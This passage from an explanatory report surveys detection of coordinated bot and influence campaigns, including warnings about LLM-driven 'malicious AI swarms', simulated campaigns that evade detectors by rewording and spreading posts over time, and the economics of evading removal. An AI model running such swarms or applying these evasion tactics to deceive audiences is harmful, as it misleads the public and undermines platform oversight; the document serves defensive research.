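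The researchers tried the method on five sets of Twitter data, using a different trace of coordination in each. Shared images revealed three groups totaling 315 accounts, one supporting the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and two opposing them. Posting times revealed accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies in bursts, apparently so that somebody could sell at a higher price.

This approach needs no labelled bots, so it can find new kinds of campaign. It can also find accounts that look human when examined individually. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of the five datasets, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. The method cannot tell whether those accounts were convincing bots or people working together.

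### How much similarity chance explains

The third step always produces links, because some pairs have to be the most similar. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) used a much stricter threshold, keeping the top 0.001% of links, and found 11 groups containing 542 of 49,333 accounts. A strict threshold limits the number of suspects, but it doesn't show how many groups would have appeared if nobody had coordinated.

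In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimate how often chance alone would make two accounts as similar as they are. To do this, they reassign the items that accounts shared, such as hashtags, at random, while roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because very active accounts use many of the same popular hashtags whether or not they know each other.

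With this correction, Silva and colleagues tried to pick out the accounts in nine operations that a platform had already identified. They combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links. The best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75, but results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. An AUC of 0.34 means the Iranian accounts usually looked less coordinated than the ordinary accounts in the comparison. The method could not score about half of the operations' accounts because they had been too inactive.

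Some groups leave too little evidence for any method. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out the limit for a group of k accounts hidden among n. They start with a p-value for each pair, which is the chance that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. Independent pairs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of −ln p is 1. If that average is 1 + μ for coordinated pairs, then μ measures the strength of the signal. Unless the group is very large, no test can reliably tell whether it exists when μ is below about

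√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)).

Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is 1.24 for a group of 10 and 0.31 for a group of 100. This means a typical pair would need a p-value of about 0.11 in the small group and 0.27 in the large one, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. A large campaign can therefore be detectable even if every pair of its accounts looks only slightly unusual. These limits apply to the best test that could exist, which might have to check every possible group, and tests fast enough to run need a stronger signal.

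A detector can find coordinated accounts more easily by combining traces of their activity, such as retweets, links, hashtags and replies. If M traces are independent and equally strong, the signal needed from each falls by a factor of √M, so with four traces it halves. A detector that uses all four may therefore find a group that it couldn't find from retweets alone.

Iannucci and colleagues also tested search algorithms on 26 known operations. The algorithms nearly always found a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, even when that group was not the operation, so finding such a group is weak evidence of a covert campaign. The results also depended on how the researchers defined chance, for example whether they allowed for people reacting to the same viral post at the same time. They cite Pantè and colleagues, who found that the evidence for coordination between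 states disappeared when they added ordinary accounts to an analysis of state campaigns.

### The warning about AI swarms

All of these methods look for similarity, and LLMs make it cheap to vary what accounts say. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, set out the best-known version of this concern. One of the 22 authors, Filippo Menczer, helped to develop the four-step method. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

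- The agents keep lasting identities and remember past interactions.
- They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Earlier campaigns used templates and fixed schedules, so their accounts posted similar text at similar times, which is what detectors look for. Each agent in a swarm could write in the slang of a different community and post at a different time. The article argues that this can defeat older detectors, and that swarms might learn to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

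Schroeder and colleagues still recommend detection. They call for detectors that monitor live traffic continuously, with public audits, and for tests against simulated swarms. They describe defence as an arms race in which the goal is to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely, "not foolproof prevention". By that standard, a detector that misses many swarms can still be worth having if it forces operators to spend more.

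The article is a forecast and reports no experiments of its own. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, reports that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and AI supplies volume, translation and variation.

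In one simulation, AI agents left obvious signs of acting as a group, though no one had told them to coordinate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put ten agents with orders to promote a candidate and a hashtag on a simulated social network with 40 agents playing ordinary users. The ten campaigners knew their goal but not which other accounts shared it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary users' posts. They were also more than twice as similar in what they reshared. When the researchers told them who their teammates were, or let them discuss strategy, they became slightly more alike.

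All ten campaigners had the same instructions, though, and none were told to avoid detection. The simulation therefore shows what a swarm would look like if its operator were careless, as the fox8 botnet's operator was.

### TeleTwin's test with known campaigns

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much variation hurts detection by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. The real data consisted of 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, covering the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. The test therefore concerned channels, which are feeds that their owners broadcast to subscribers, rather than personal accounts.

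Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested 20 kinds of campaign. They used an LLM to generate each kind three times and never posted any of the campaigns on Telegram. Most campaigns had ten channels, each imitating the voice of a real one. Each day, a channel had ten ordinary posts about the news and either one or four posts promoting a fictional story, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open.

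The study compared five detectors. Each counted how often two channels matched, adjusted for how much the channels posted, and scored a channel by its five strongest matches. Four looked for identical text, shared links, synchronised timing and similar wording, respectively. The fifth used a language model that turns a post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it could match a post with a paraphrase, or an English post with a Russian one. The table gives each detector's AUC on seven of the campaigns, which had ten channels each.

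| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, same time, shared link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied text, spread over hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, same time | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half English and half Russian, spread over hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
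| Vague story, reworded, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story, each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors did well only when the campaign contained the signal they were built to detect. Without it, their AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This confirms the *Science* article's claim about older detectors.

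The detector that compared meaning performed much better. It had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign with four promotional posts a day, whatever the wording, timing or language. The channels still have to post the same story, even if an LLM words it differently each time.

### Quiet campaigns

With one promotional post a day, the meaning detector still had an AUC of 0.94 when the channels reworded the message and 0.87 when each restated it in its own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found an average of only one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second. An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, a campaign channel ranks below 6% of the real ones. With up to 195 real channels, that is up to about 12 channels, enough to fill the top ten.

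The quiet campaigns may have blended in because some real channels scored just as high. By a rough calculation that assumes every version of the story matched, a channel with four promotional posts among 14 a day would score about 1.4, and one with a single promotional post among 11 would score about 0.45. Over one week in July, a tenth of the real channels scored more than 0.44. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, because channels that relay the same news agencies keep doing so.

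Posting less may also make a campaign less effective. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated a debate in which 80 AI agents tried to change the views of 200 simulated people. The agents had a clear effect when they posted in every round, but almost none when they posted in every eighth round. Early detection also mattered. When the researchers removed the agents after 10 of the 50 rounds, opinion largely returned to where it would have been without them, but removing them after 30 rounds left most of the change in place. LLMs also played the simulated people, so the study is only weak evidence about real audiences.

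To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the meaning detector had to flag 16.6% of real channels. About four out of five flagged channels would then be real. For the campaigns with four promotional posts a day, it flagged at most 0.3% of real channels.

The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. In the hardest campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that collect publicly available intelligence, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording had a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

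There were only eight Israeli channels, too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. But the pattern has a plausible cause, which is that channels that relay the same sources resemble one another. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would wrongly accuse some political communities far more often than others, and which communities those were would depend on the detector it chose.

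### When ordinary posts are written by AI too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated the Telegram channels. An LLM played 100 of them, imitating each channel's earlier posts, while 20 state-linked channels repeated their real messages. When the researchers added campaign channels, every detector failed. For a reworded campaign with four promotional posts a day, the meaning detector's AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another, compared with 1.00 for the same kind of campaign in the real data. Across all the simulated campaigns, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others.

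Part of the difference came from dilution, since the campaign channels in the simulation published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, and the story made up only 8% of their output. But the story made up about the same share in the quiet campaigns, and the detector still reached 0.87 or more on those. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from the ordinary channels, whose median similarity score was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation. All the simulated channels used one LLM to comment on the same news, so even the ordinary ones looked like a coordinated campaign.

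Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms may move in this direction as more people write with AI, and some evidence supports this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people's essays were more alike when they wrote with an LLM, and another by Doshi and Hauser with a similar result for short stories. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites further studies in which LLMs made their users' writing more uniform.

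Nobody knows how large the effect on social media will be. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most research compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, and offers little evidence about people who use AI for help. The simulation is an extreme case because every author used the same model. Its channels also wrote about the Gaza and Iran conflicts far more often than the real ones did, which made the simulated channels more alike. In practice, people use different models, edit the results and have different things to say. But even a rise in similarity much smaller than 40-fold could hide quiet campaigns, because their similarity levels already overlap with those of ordinary channels.

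### What synthetic campaigns leave out

TeleTwin's results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for real data. The invented campaigns did not adapt to the detectors, whereas a real operator might change tactics after noticing which accounts disappear. The same LLM wrote every campaign channel's ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, which may have made the channels easier to link. The dataset was tiny compared with a whole platform, where many more innocent groups would resemble one another by chance.

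However, the detectors were simple. Each applied a fixed threshold to one kind of public signal, although Iannucci and colleagues' theory suggests that combining several would work better. The campaign channels also had no devices or network addresses to compare. Meta found the gift-card fraud through shared devices, which rewording posts would not have hidden.

Tests on past operations, by contrast, involve real operators, but only those a platform has already caught. Silva and colleagues' test results vary widely, which suggests that neither kind of test can give a single figure for how well coordination detection works.

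### Real movements and covert campaigns

Even a perfect coordination detector would flag many legitimate groups, because political movements coordinate on purpose. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, the largest group they found on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. After deaths from gun violence, the app sent President Trump tweets calling for stricter gun control. The posts matched because software had written them, but people may well have installed the app because they agreed with its message.

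Groups can also look coordinated when nobody has organised them. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) measured how similar posts were in meaning and found that ordinary discussions typically scored 0.2 to 0.3. A small Reddit forum on military affairs scored 0.51 to 0.62, because its members stick to a narrow subject and use the same technical vocabulary.

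*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) compared state-run operations with ordinary Twitter communities and found some of the same patterns of coordination in ordinary political communities. It recommends treating coordination as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no detector will count too many accounts as part of a disinformation campaign. Some cases remain unclear even after a closer look. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) examined accounts promoting the American protests against COVID-19 restrictions. Three closely linked accounts wrote their own posts and had real conversations with other users, and their links weren't strong enough to show whether anyone was directing them.

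A successful covert campaign makes this confusion worse. In some of TeleTwin's simulations, ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, and between 10 and 15 of them began repeating its story in their own words. The detector then wrongly flagged many of these channels. A platform that removed every channel telling the story would remove ordinary channels along with the operator's.

A covert campaign differs from a movement in who is behind the accounts and whether they are hiding it, and the content of posts often doesn't reveal either. Data on devices and account histories can help when one operator runs all the accounts. Such data help much less with what *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls cyborg propaganda, in which an organiser sends an instruction through an app, an LLM writes a different post for each supporter in that person's own style,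 and the supporters publish the posts from their own accounts. The supporters are real people who may believe everything they post, and the audience is misled only about how independent they are.

Kunst and colleagues base this description partly on companies' advertising, which may exaggerate what the products can do. But they also cite a journalist who investigated one such product, LogiVote, and found that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They acknowledge that the same tools could help people who struggle to express their views, or scattered activists who would otherwise go unheard. Because platforms would struggle to justify banning citizens for posting opinions they actually hold, Kunst and colleagues want regulators to make the companies behind the apps disclose who is directing a campaign. These companies sell their services openly and depend on app stores, so they are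 much easier to find than the operator of a botnet.

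## The contest between operators and detectors as a game

Platforms change their detectors when bots get through, and operators change their bots when platforms remove them. Researchers can study where this contest ends using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. The field has produced the most formal argument for long-run pessimism about detection, as well as the best reasons to doubt that argument.

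### Players, moves and payoffs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) set out an early version of the game, using email spam as its example. On social media, the players would be a platform and an operator. The platform chooses a detector, including which signals are worth the expense of measuring. The operator then decides which features of the bots to change. The platform gains when it catches a bot and loses when it misses one or flags a person. The operator gains when a bot gets through, but loses something with each change it makes. Both players know each other's gains and losses, and the operator knows exactly how the detector works.

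The detector in this game adds up points for each signal and flags any account whose total passes a threshold. The operator looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a bot's total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than evading detection is worth.

Suppose a bot scores five points over a platform's detection threshold. Better text would take off three points and cost the operator 1 cent, posting less would take off two and cost 20 cents in lost income, and an older account would take off four and cost $3. The cheapest way to remove all five points is to use better text and post less, for 21 cents. If the platform changes its scoring so that better text takes off only one point, the cheapest way is to use better text and an older account, for $3.01. An operator who expects to earn $1 from the bot would pay 21 cents but not $3.01. A platform should therefore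 weight signals partly by how much they cost to fake, even if a signal that is cheaper to fake separates today's bots from people just as well.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simple version of the game, where every change the spammer might make either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. In general, finding an equilibrium takes knowledge that neither side has and an impractical amount of computing. They therefore studied a single round, in which the spammer responds to an ordinary filter and the filter's owner responds to the spammer. In their tests, a filter that anticipated the spammer's changes could do far better than an ordinary one.

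In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton study how detectors perform after the two sides have adapted to each other. Judged by performance after adaptation, a detector that catches 95% of bots at launch but 60% a year later is worse than one that catches 80% throughout.

### Who moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which the detector's owner, called Jury, publishes a rule. The other player, called Contestant, sees the rule and spends resources to look better under it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move first and the other responds. Jury wants the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant responds.

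For example, suppose that all bots are less than a year old and all human accounts are older. If passing as human is worth $2 to an operator and each extra year of account age costs $1, the operator will buy up to two years. A platform that foresees this should trust only accounts that are more than three years old. That stops the bots, but it also shuts out everybody who joined between one and three years ago.

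Even with full information, Jury may not be able to work out its best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write emails that get past it. If the filter's owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers in effect move first, because they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the slower side becomes the leader of the Stackelberg game.

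Platforms were expected to adapt faster than bot operators because they have more computing power and data. Operators could remove that advantage by using AI agents that can redesign a botnet overnight.

A detector's record is a poor guide to how it will do against opponents who respond to it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures a learner's performance by "Stackelberg regret", which compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule, allowing for how opponents would have behaved under that rule. Ordinary regret assumes they would have behaved as they did. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, proved that doing well on one measure can mean doing badly on the other. A platform that picks whichever detector would have caught the most bots last month may therefore pick one that operators would have quickly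 evaded if it had been in use.

### Secret and changing detectors

Platforms don't publish their detectors, so operators know less than these models assume. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. But they also found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough to evade a simple detector that adds up weighted signals, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data.

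Secrecy thus delays operators and makes them spend money on experiments, though the amounts may be small. If an operator had to lose 1,000 accounts at 50 cents each to learn what triggers a detector, the experiment would cost $500, or one cent per account for a network of 50,000.

Changing the detector makes such lessons go out of date, and unpredictable changes work better. Suppose a platform can run only one of two checks each day, and an operator can defeat only one of them. If the platform always runs the same check, the operator learns which one it is and the bots survive. If the platform picks a check at random each day, every bot has a one in two chance each day of facing the check it can't pass, and only about 3% of bots last five days. This at least slows the operator's learning, and Boneh and colleagues' pessimism about deepfakes depends on that learning being quick.

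### The equilibrium in which detection fails

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues, describes the machine learning method that is the formal basis for long-run pessimism about bot detection. One neural network, the generator, produces imitations of real data. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an example is real. Each improves by training against the other. We can think of a bot operator on social media as the generator and a bot detector as the discriminator.

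Let p_human(x) be how often people produce some signal x, and p_bot(x) how often bots do. The discriminator scores ln D when it gives a human example a probability D of being human, and ln(1 − D) when it gives a bot that probability. If bots and people are equally common, its average score for x is proportional to

p_human(x) × ln D + p_bot(x) × ln(1 − D).

This is highest when p_human(x)/D equals p_bot(x)/(1 − D), which gives

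D(x) = p_human(x) / [p_human(x) + p_bot(x)].

If people produce a signal three times as often as bots, the best estimate is 0.75.

The generator is trained to lower the discriminator's score. Against the best possible discriminator, the lowest score it can reach is −ln 4, or about −1.39, and it gets there only by producing every signal exactly as often as people do, which makes the total variation distance zero. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so the detector does no better than chance. On a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, the best detector would instead give every account a 95% chance of being human.

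The theorem identifies where perfect training would end but doesn't show that a real contest reaches that point. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains that the proof that the generator reaches it requires the discriminator to be optimal at every step, whereas real discriminators learn from a limited number of examples.

### How real operators differ from a generator

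Unlike a generator, which can change any part of its output for free, a bot operator has to pay for phone numbers, devices and old accounts. An operator who stops making changes when they would cost more than they earn leaves differences between its bots and real users that a detector can use.

The generator also gets constant feedback during training on how to alter each example to fool the discriminator. But an operator may find out only that an account has disappeared, perhaps days later and without a reason. This objection is weaker for bots trained by reinforcement learning, which can improve from a simple reward for getting past a detector, as in the game in *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024).

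Finally, a generator has no purpose except to pass as real, while an operator has a message to push.

These objections apply more strongly to some signals than to others. Operators can now imitate human writing at almost no cost and check a draft against public detectors before posting it. The pessimistic equilibrium is therefore a reasonable guide to detection based on single posts, but a much poorer guide to detection based on account age or shared devices.

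### Why detectors react late

Cresci argues in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that detection has always lagged behind bot operators, because researchers and platforms start to build a new detector only after they notice a group of misbehaving accounts that existing methods miss. Until the new detector is ready, the operators can do more or less as they like. Cresci suggests that this delay may explain why bots' influence didn't seem to fall as the number of detection methods grew.

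Cresci's other criticism is that most machine learning algorithms rely on data that is stationary (its patterns stay the same over time) and neutral (its source isn't trying to mislead anyone). Data on bots is neither, because bots change and their operators set out to fool the detector. Regular retraining deals with the change better than with the deception. Dalvi and colleagues had already pointed out that methods for following gradual changes in data don't allow for changes caused by the detector itself.

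Cresci hopes researchers can get ahead of operators by inventing new bots first. They could simulate bots that evade current detectors, find out why they get through, and add them to the training data. A generative adversarial network could do some of this automatically. Its inventors mainly wanted the generator, but researchers could use the discriminator as a detector. By 2020 one team had used such a network to create artificial bots that improved other detectors.

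Cresci admits that nobody knows how to ensure that invented bots resemble future ones. Later results are mixed. Trokhymovych and colleagues built much better detectors by training them on imitated messages, but these detectors did far worse on single tweets from fox8.

Defenders can also act early by spying on botnets. In *Deployment and Exploitation of Deceptive Honeybots in Social Networks*, Zhu, Clark and colleagues propose "honeybots", accounts that pose as part of a botnet to collect its instructions. A honeybot has to obey some commands to stay trusted, which may harm other users. In their model, the more harm obeying does, the less often the honeybot should obey. They tested the idea only in simulations of botnets that spread malicious software, and assumed that the ordinary bots follow a fixed program.

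### When a bot account pays for itself

Operators who work for money don't need undetectable accounts. They need accounts that last long enough to pay for themselves.

Suppose an account costs c dollars and earns v dollars a day, and the platform removes it with probability h each day. It lasts 1/h days on average and earns v/h in total, so it makes a profit only if v/h is greater than c. An account that costs $0.50 and earns $0.02 a day has to last 25 days to break even. The platform can therefore make such accounts unprofitable by removing 4% of them a day, even though most will survive for a week. At the same earnings, the platform would have to remove 20% a day if an account cost $0.10, but only 0.4% a day if it cost $5.

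Platforms can also raise the cost of accounts by blocking them at registration. If each attempt costs an operator $0.50 and the platform blocks nine out of ten, each successful registration costs $5 on average.

An operator can respond by promoting less, so that the accounts last longer. Suppose an account that promotes something in every post earns $0.02 a day and faces a 20% daily risk of removal. Suppose also that its income falls in proportion to the share q of its posts that are promotional, while its risk of removal falls with q². The evidence against a small difference grows in the same way. An operator who replaces every lost account then makes a daily profit per account of

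0.02q − 0.2cq²,

which is highest when q = 0.05/c. With accounts at $0.10, the operator does best by promoting in half of all posts, and the platform removes 5% of the accounts a day. With accounts at $0.50, the best share is a tenth, the platform removes only 0.2% a day, and the profit falls from 0.5 cents to 0.1 cents. More expensive accounts thus lead to bots that are harder to find but do less. Running costs, which this calculation leaves out, could wipe out such a small profit altogether.

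### What accounts cost

Researchers at Cambridge track one part of the real cost, the price of phone verification. Most platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who registers, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by Anton Dek and colleagues, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table takes average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and adds the break-even points for an account that earns $0.02 a day.

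| Country of the phone number | Average price | Days an account must last | Daily removals that stop it paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 4 | 25% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 5 | 20% |
| United States | $0.26 | 13 | 8% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 162 | 0.6% |
| Japan | $4.93 | 247 | 0.4% |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The average price of a verification also differs by platform, from $0.10 for X or Instagram to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology* puts the typical price at around 50 cents, but many verifications cost much less. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

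These prices cover only an attempt at verification, which may fail, and the operator still has to give the account a profile and some history. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged $0.26 per attempt, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and about $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since many platforms block cheap virtual numbers but can't easily tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

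A country that makes SIM cards harder to get raises the price of its phone numbers, but operators can often use numbers from elsewhere. Roozenbeek notes that somebody can register a Facebook account in Russia and post about American elections without most users noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the phone number reveals the country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because operators needed local numbers. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

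### The price of flagging people

A platform could make almost any bot unprofitable if it didn't mind removing people too. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, the platform should flag an account only if

p(bot) / p(human) > loss from flagging a person / loss from missing a bot,

where the probabilities on the left take the account's signals into account. If wrongly removing a person is nine times as bad as missing a bot, the platform should be at least 90% sure before it removes an account. When 5% of accounts are bots, this requires signals that are 171 times as common among bots as among people. A milder response needs less evidence. In October 2026 X began asking flagged accounts to take a test, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). If bothering a person with a test is only as bad as missing a bot, signals 19 times as common among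 bots are enough.

The price of accounts affects how many people a platform has to flag. In this example, a detector gives every account on the platform a new score each day, and bots score two standard deviations higher than people on average, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. The table shows how many of the 950,000 people the platform would flag each day if it set the threshold just low enough to make bots unprofitable.

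| Cost of a bot account | Share of bots removed daily | People flagged daily |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20% | 2,100 |
| $0.50 | 4% | 84 |
| $5.00 | 0.4% | 2 |

The detector is the same in every row. Raising the price of an account from $0.10 to $5 reduces the number of people flagged a thousandfold, which would otherwise take a far better detector. Real scores aren't independent from day to day, so the detector would repeatedly flag the same unusual people and never catch some bots.

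Successful deterrence also makes a detector look worse. At a removal rate of 4%, a platform with 50,000 bots would at first catch 2,000 of them a day, along with the 84 people. If deterrence cut the number of bots to 1,000, the platform would catch 40 a day and still flag 84 people. Relaxing the threshold to flag fewer people could make bots profitable again.

### X's campaign against chatbot spam

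In 2026 X tried to change all three numbers in the break-even calculation. In January it reduced what spam could earn by cutting off apps that paid users for posting about cryptocurrencies, according to BeInCrypto. In February it closed the cheapest route for automated replies by blocking scripts that used its ordinary developer plans to reply to popular posts, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. In April X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Social Media Today, or about 300,000 a day if it kept up that rate. In July it started using AI to find accounts that beg for engagement and exclude them from its revenue-sharing programme, according to Hutchinson's *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026).

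In March, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, signalled that spam would become unprofitable within 30 days, but it didn't for everyone. In late July, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected about a day of Bier's updates on the campaign. Most of the 42,000 accounts had been posting about AI to attract followers, in the hope that AI companies would pay them for promotion. When a user mentioned that spammers had begun writing replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, Bier answered that X had blocked that method the day before. Bier wrote that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, and that the same problem would have gone on for months under the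 old Twitter.

One operator had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days, each time after X had blocked the previous method. If X had always responded within 12 to 18 hours, each method would have worked for only 11% to 16% of the time between changes. X would then have been faster than the operator, who would have needed methods that kept working after X responded. But Bier gave 12 to 18 hours as X's current response time, and X may have been slower earlier in the six months.

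At the average price of $0.10 for an X verification, an account that lasts 12 to 18 hours has to earn 13 to 20 cents a day to pay for itself. This operator kept going, which suggests that the accounts earned at least that much, cost less, or lasted longer than Bier's figure implies. Accounts that must build an audience before they can sell promotion are more vulnerable, because the operator loses everything spent on them if X removes them before the first payment.

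Everything known about the campaign comes from X. One user replied that there seemed to be millions of such accounts left. Another said X had wrongly flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review. Bier also wrote that "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated", but that figure covers only the spam X has recognised.

### Operators who don't need a profit

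A state that wants to influence an election doesn't need its accounts to earn anything. If it values a day of an account's activity at $1, it will replace a $0.50 account every day. It also may not pay market prices. Dek says state operators are hard to see in the Cambridge data because they often have their own closed infrastructure, but suspects they outsource some work to smaller vendors.

Domestic political campaigns may be just as insensitive to price. Linvill and Warren (2024) found at least 686 accounts that used LLMs to reply to real users about American elections and had posted more than 130,000 times in about seven months. Verifying those 686 accounts would have cost $178 at $0.26 each, or $3,430 at $5 each, which is still very little for a political campaign.

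Higher costs do limit operators with a fixed budget. If accounts cost c dollars each and a fraction h of them is removed each day, an operator who spends B dollars a day on replacements can keep B/(ch) accounts running. With $100 a day, accounts at $0.50 and a removal rate of 4%, that is 5,000 accounts. Doubling the removal rate would halve that number, and raising the price to $5 instead would cut it to 500. Schroeder and colleagues' aim of making manipulation more expensive therefore makes sense even against operators who will never give up, but it works better against large networks than small ones.

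A large network may also need only a few of its accounts for politics. In August 2026 X found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, around 200 of which were posting against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. If such a network makes money in other ways, its political posts cost almost nothing extra.

Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X suspended the accounts, which it linked to Iran, China and Russia, less than three weeks before the American midterm elections. New phone verifications for all 13,000 would cost about $1,300 at the average price for X. Rebuilding any history and followers the accounts had would take longer, and so close to the vote, the lost time may have mattered more than the money.

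## Proving that a user is human instead of detecting bots

If software can't pick out the bots, a platform can ask its users to prove that they are human. A proof of personhood is a check or credential showing that a real person is behind an account, and usually that each account has a different person behind it. The requirement for different people matters most against manipulation, because bot operators are human and can pass a simple test themselves for one account after another.

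### Why somebody has to vouch for users

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied a network of computers that know one another only through messages. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two computers can prove they are separate only by doing something one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one.

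Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass such tests as ten members. He also proved that, unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can use the same computer to pass it under one name after another, without limit.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop attackers from creating false identities. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets five false identities accepted can use those to vouch for any number of others. To keep attackers out without an authority, all members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at once, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for them than there are dishonest members. Douceur argued that no large network could meet these conditions.

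Douceur's theorem doesn't guarantee that an authority would do better. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing this.

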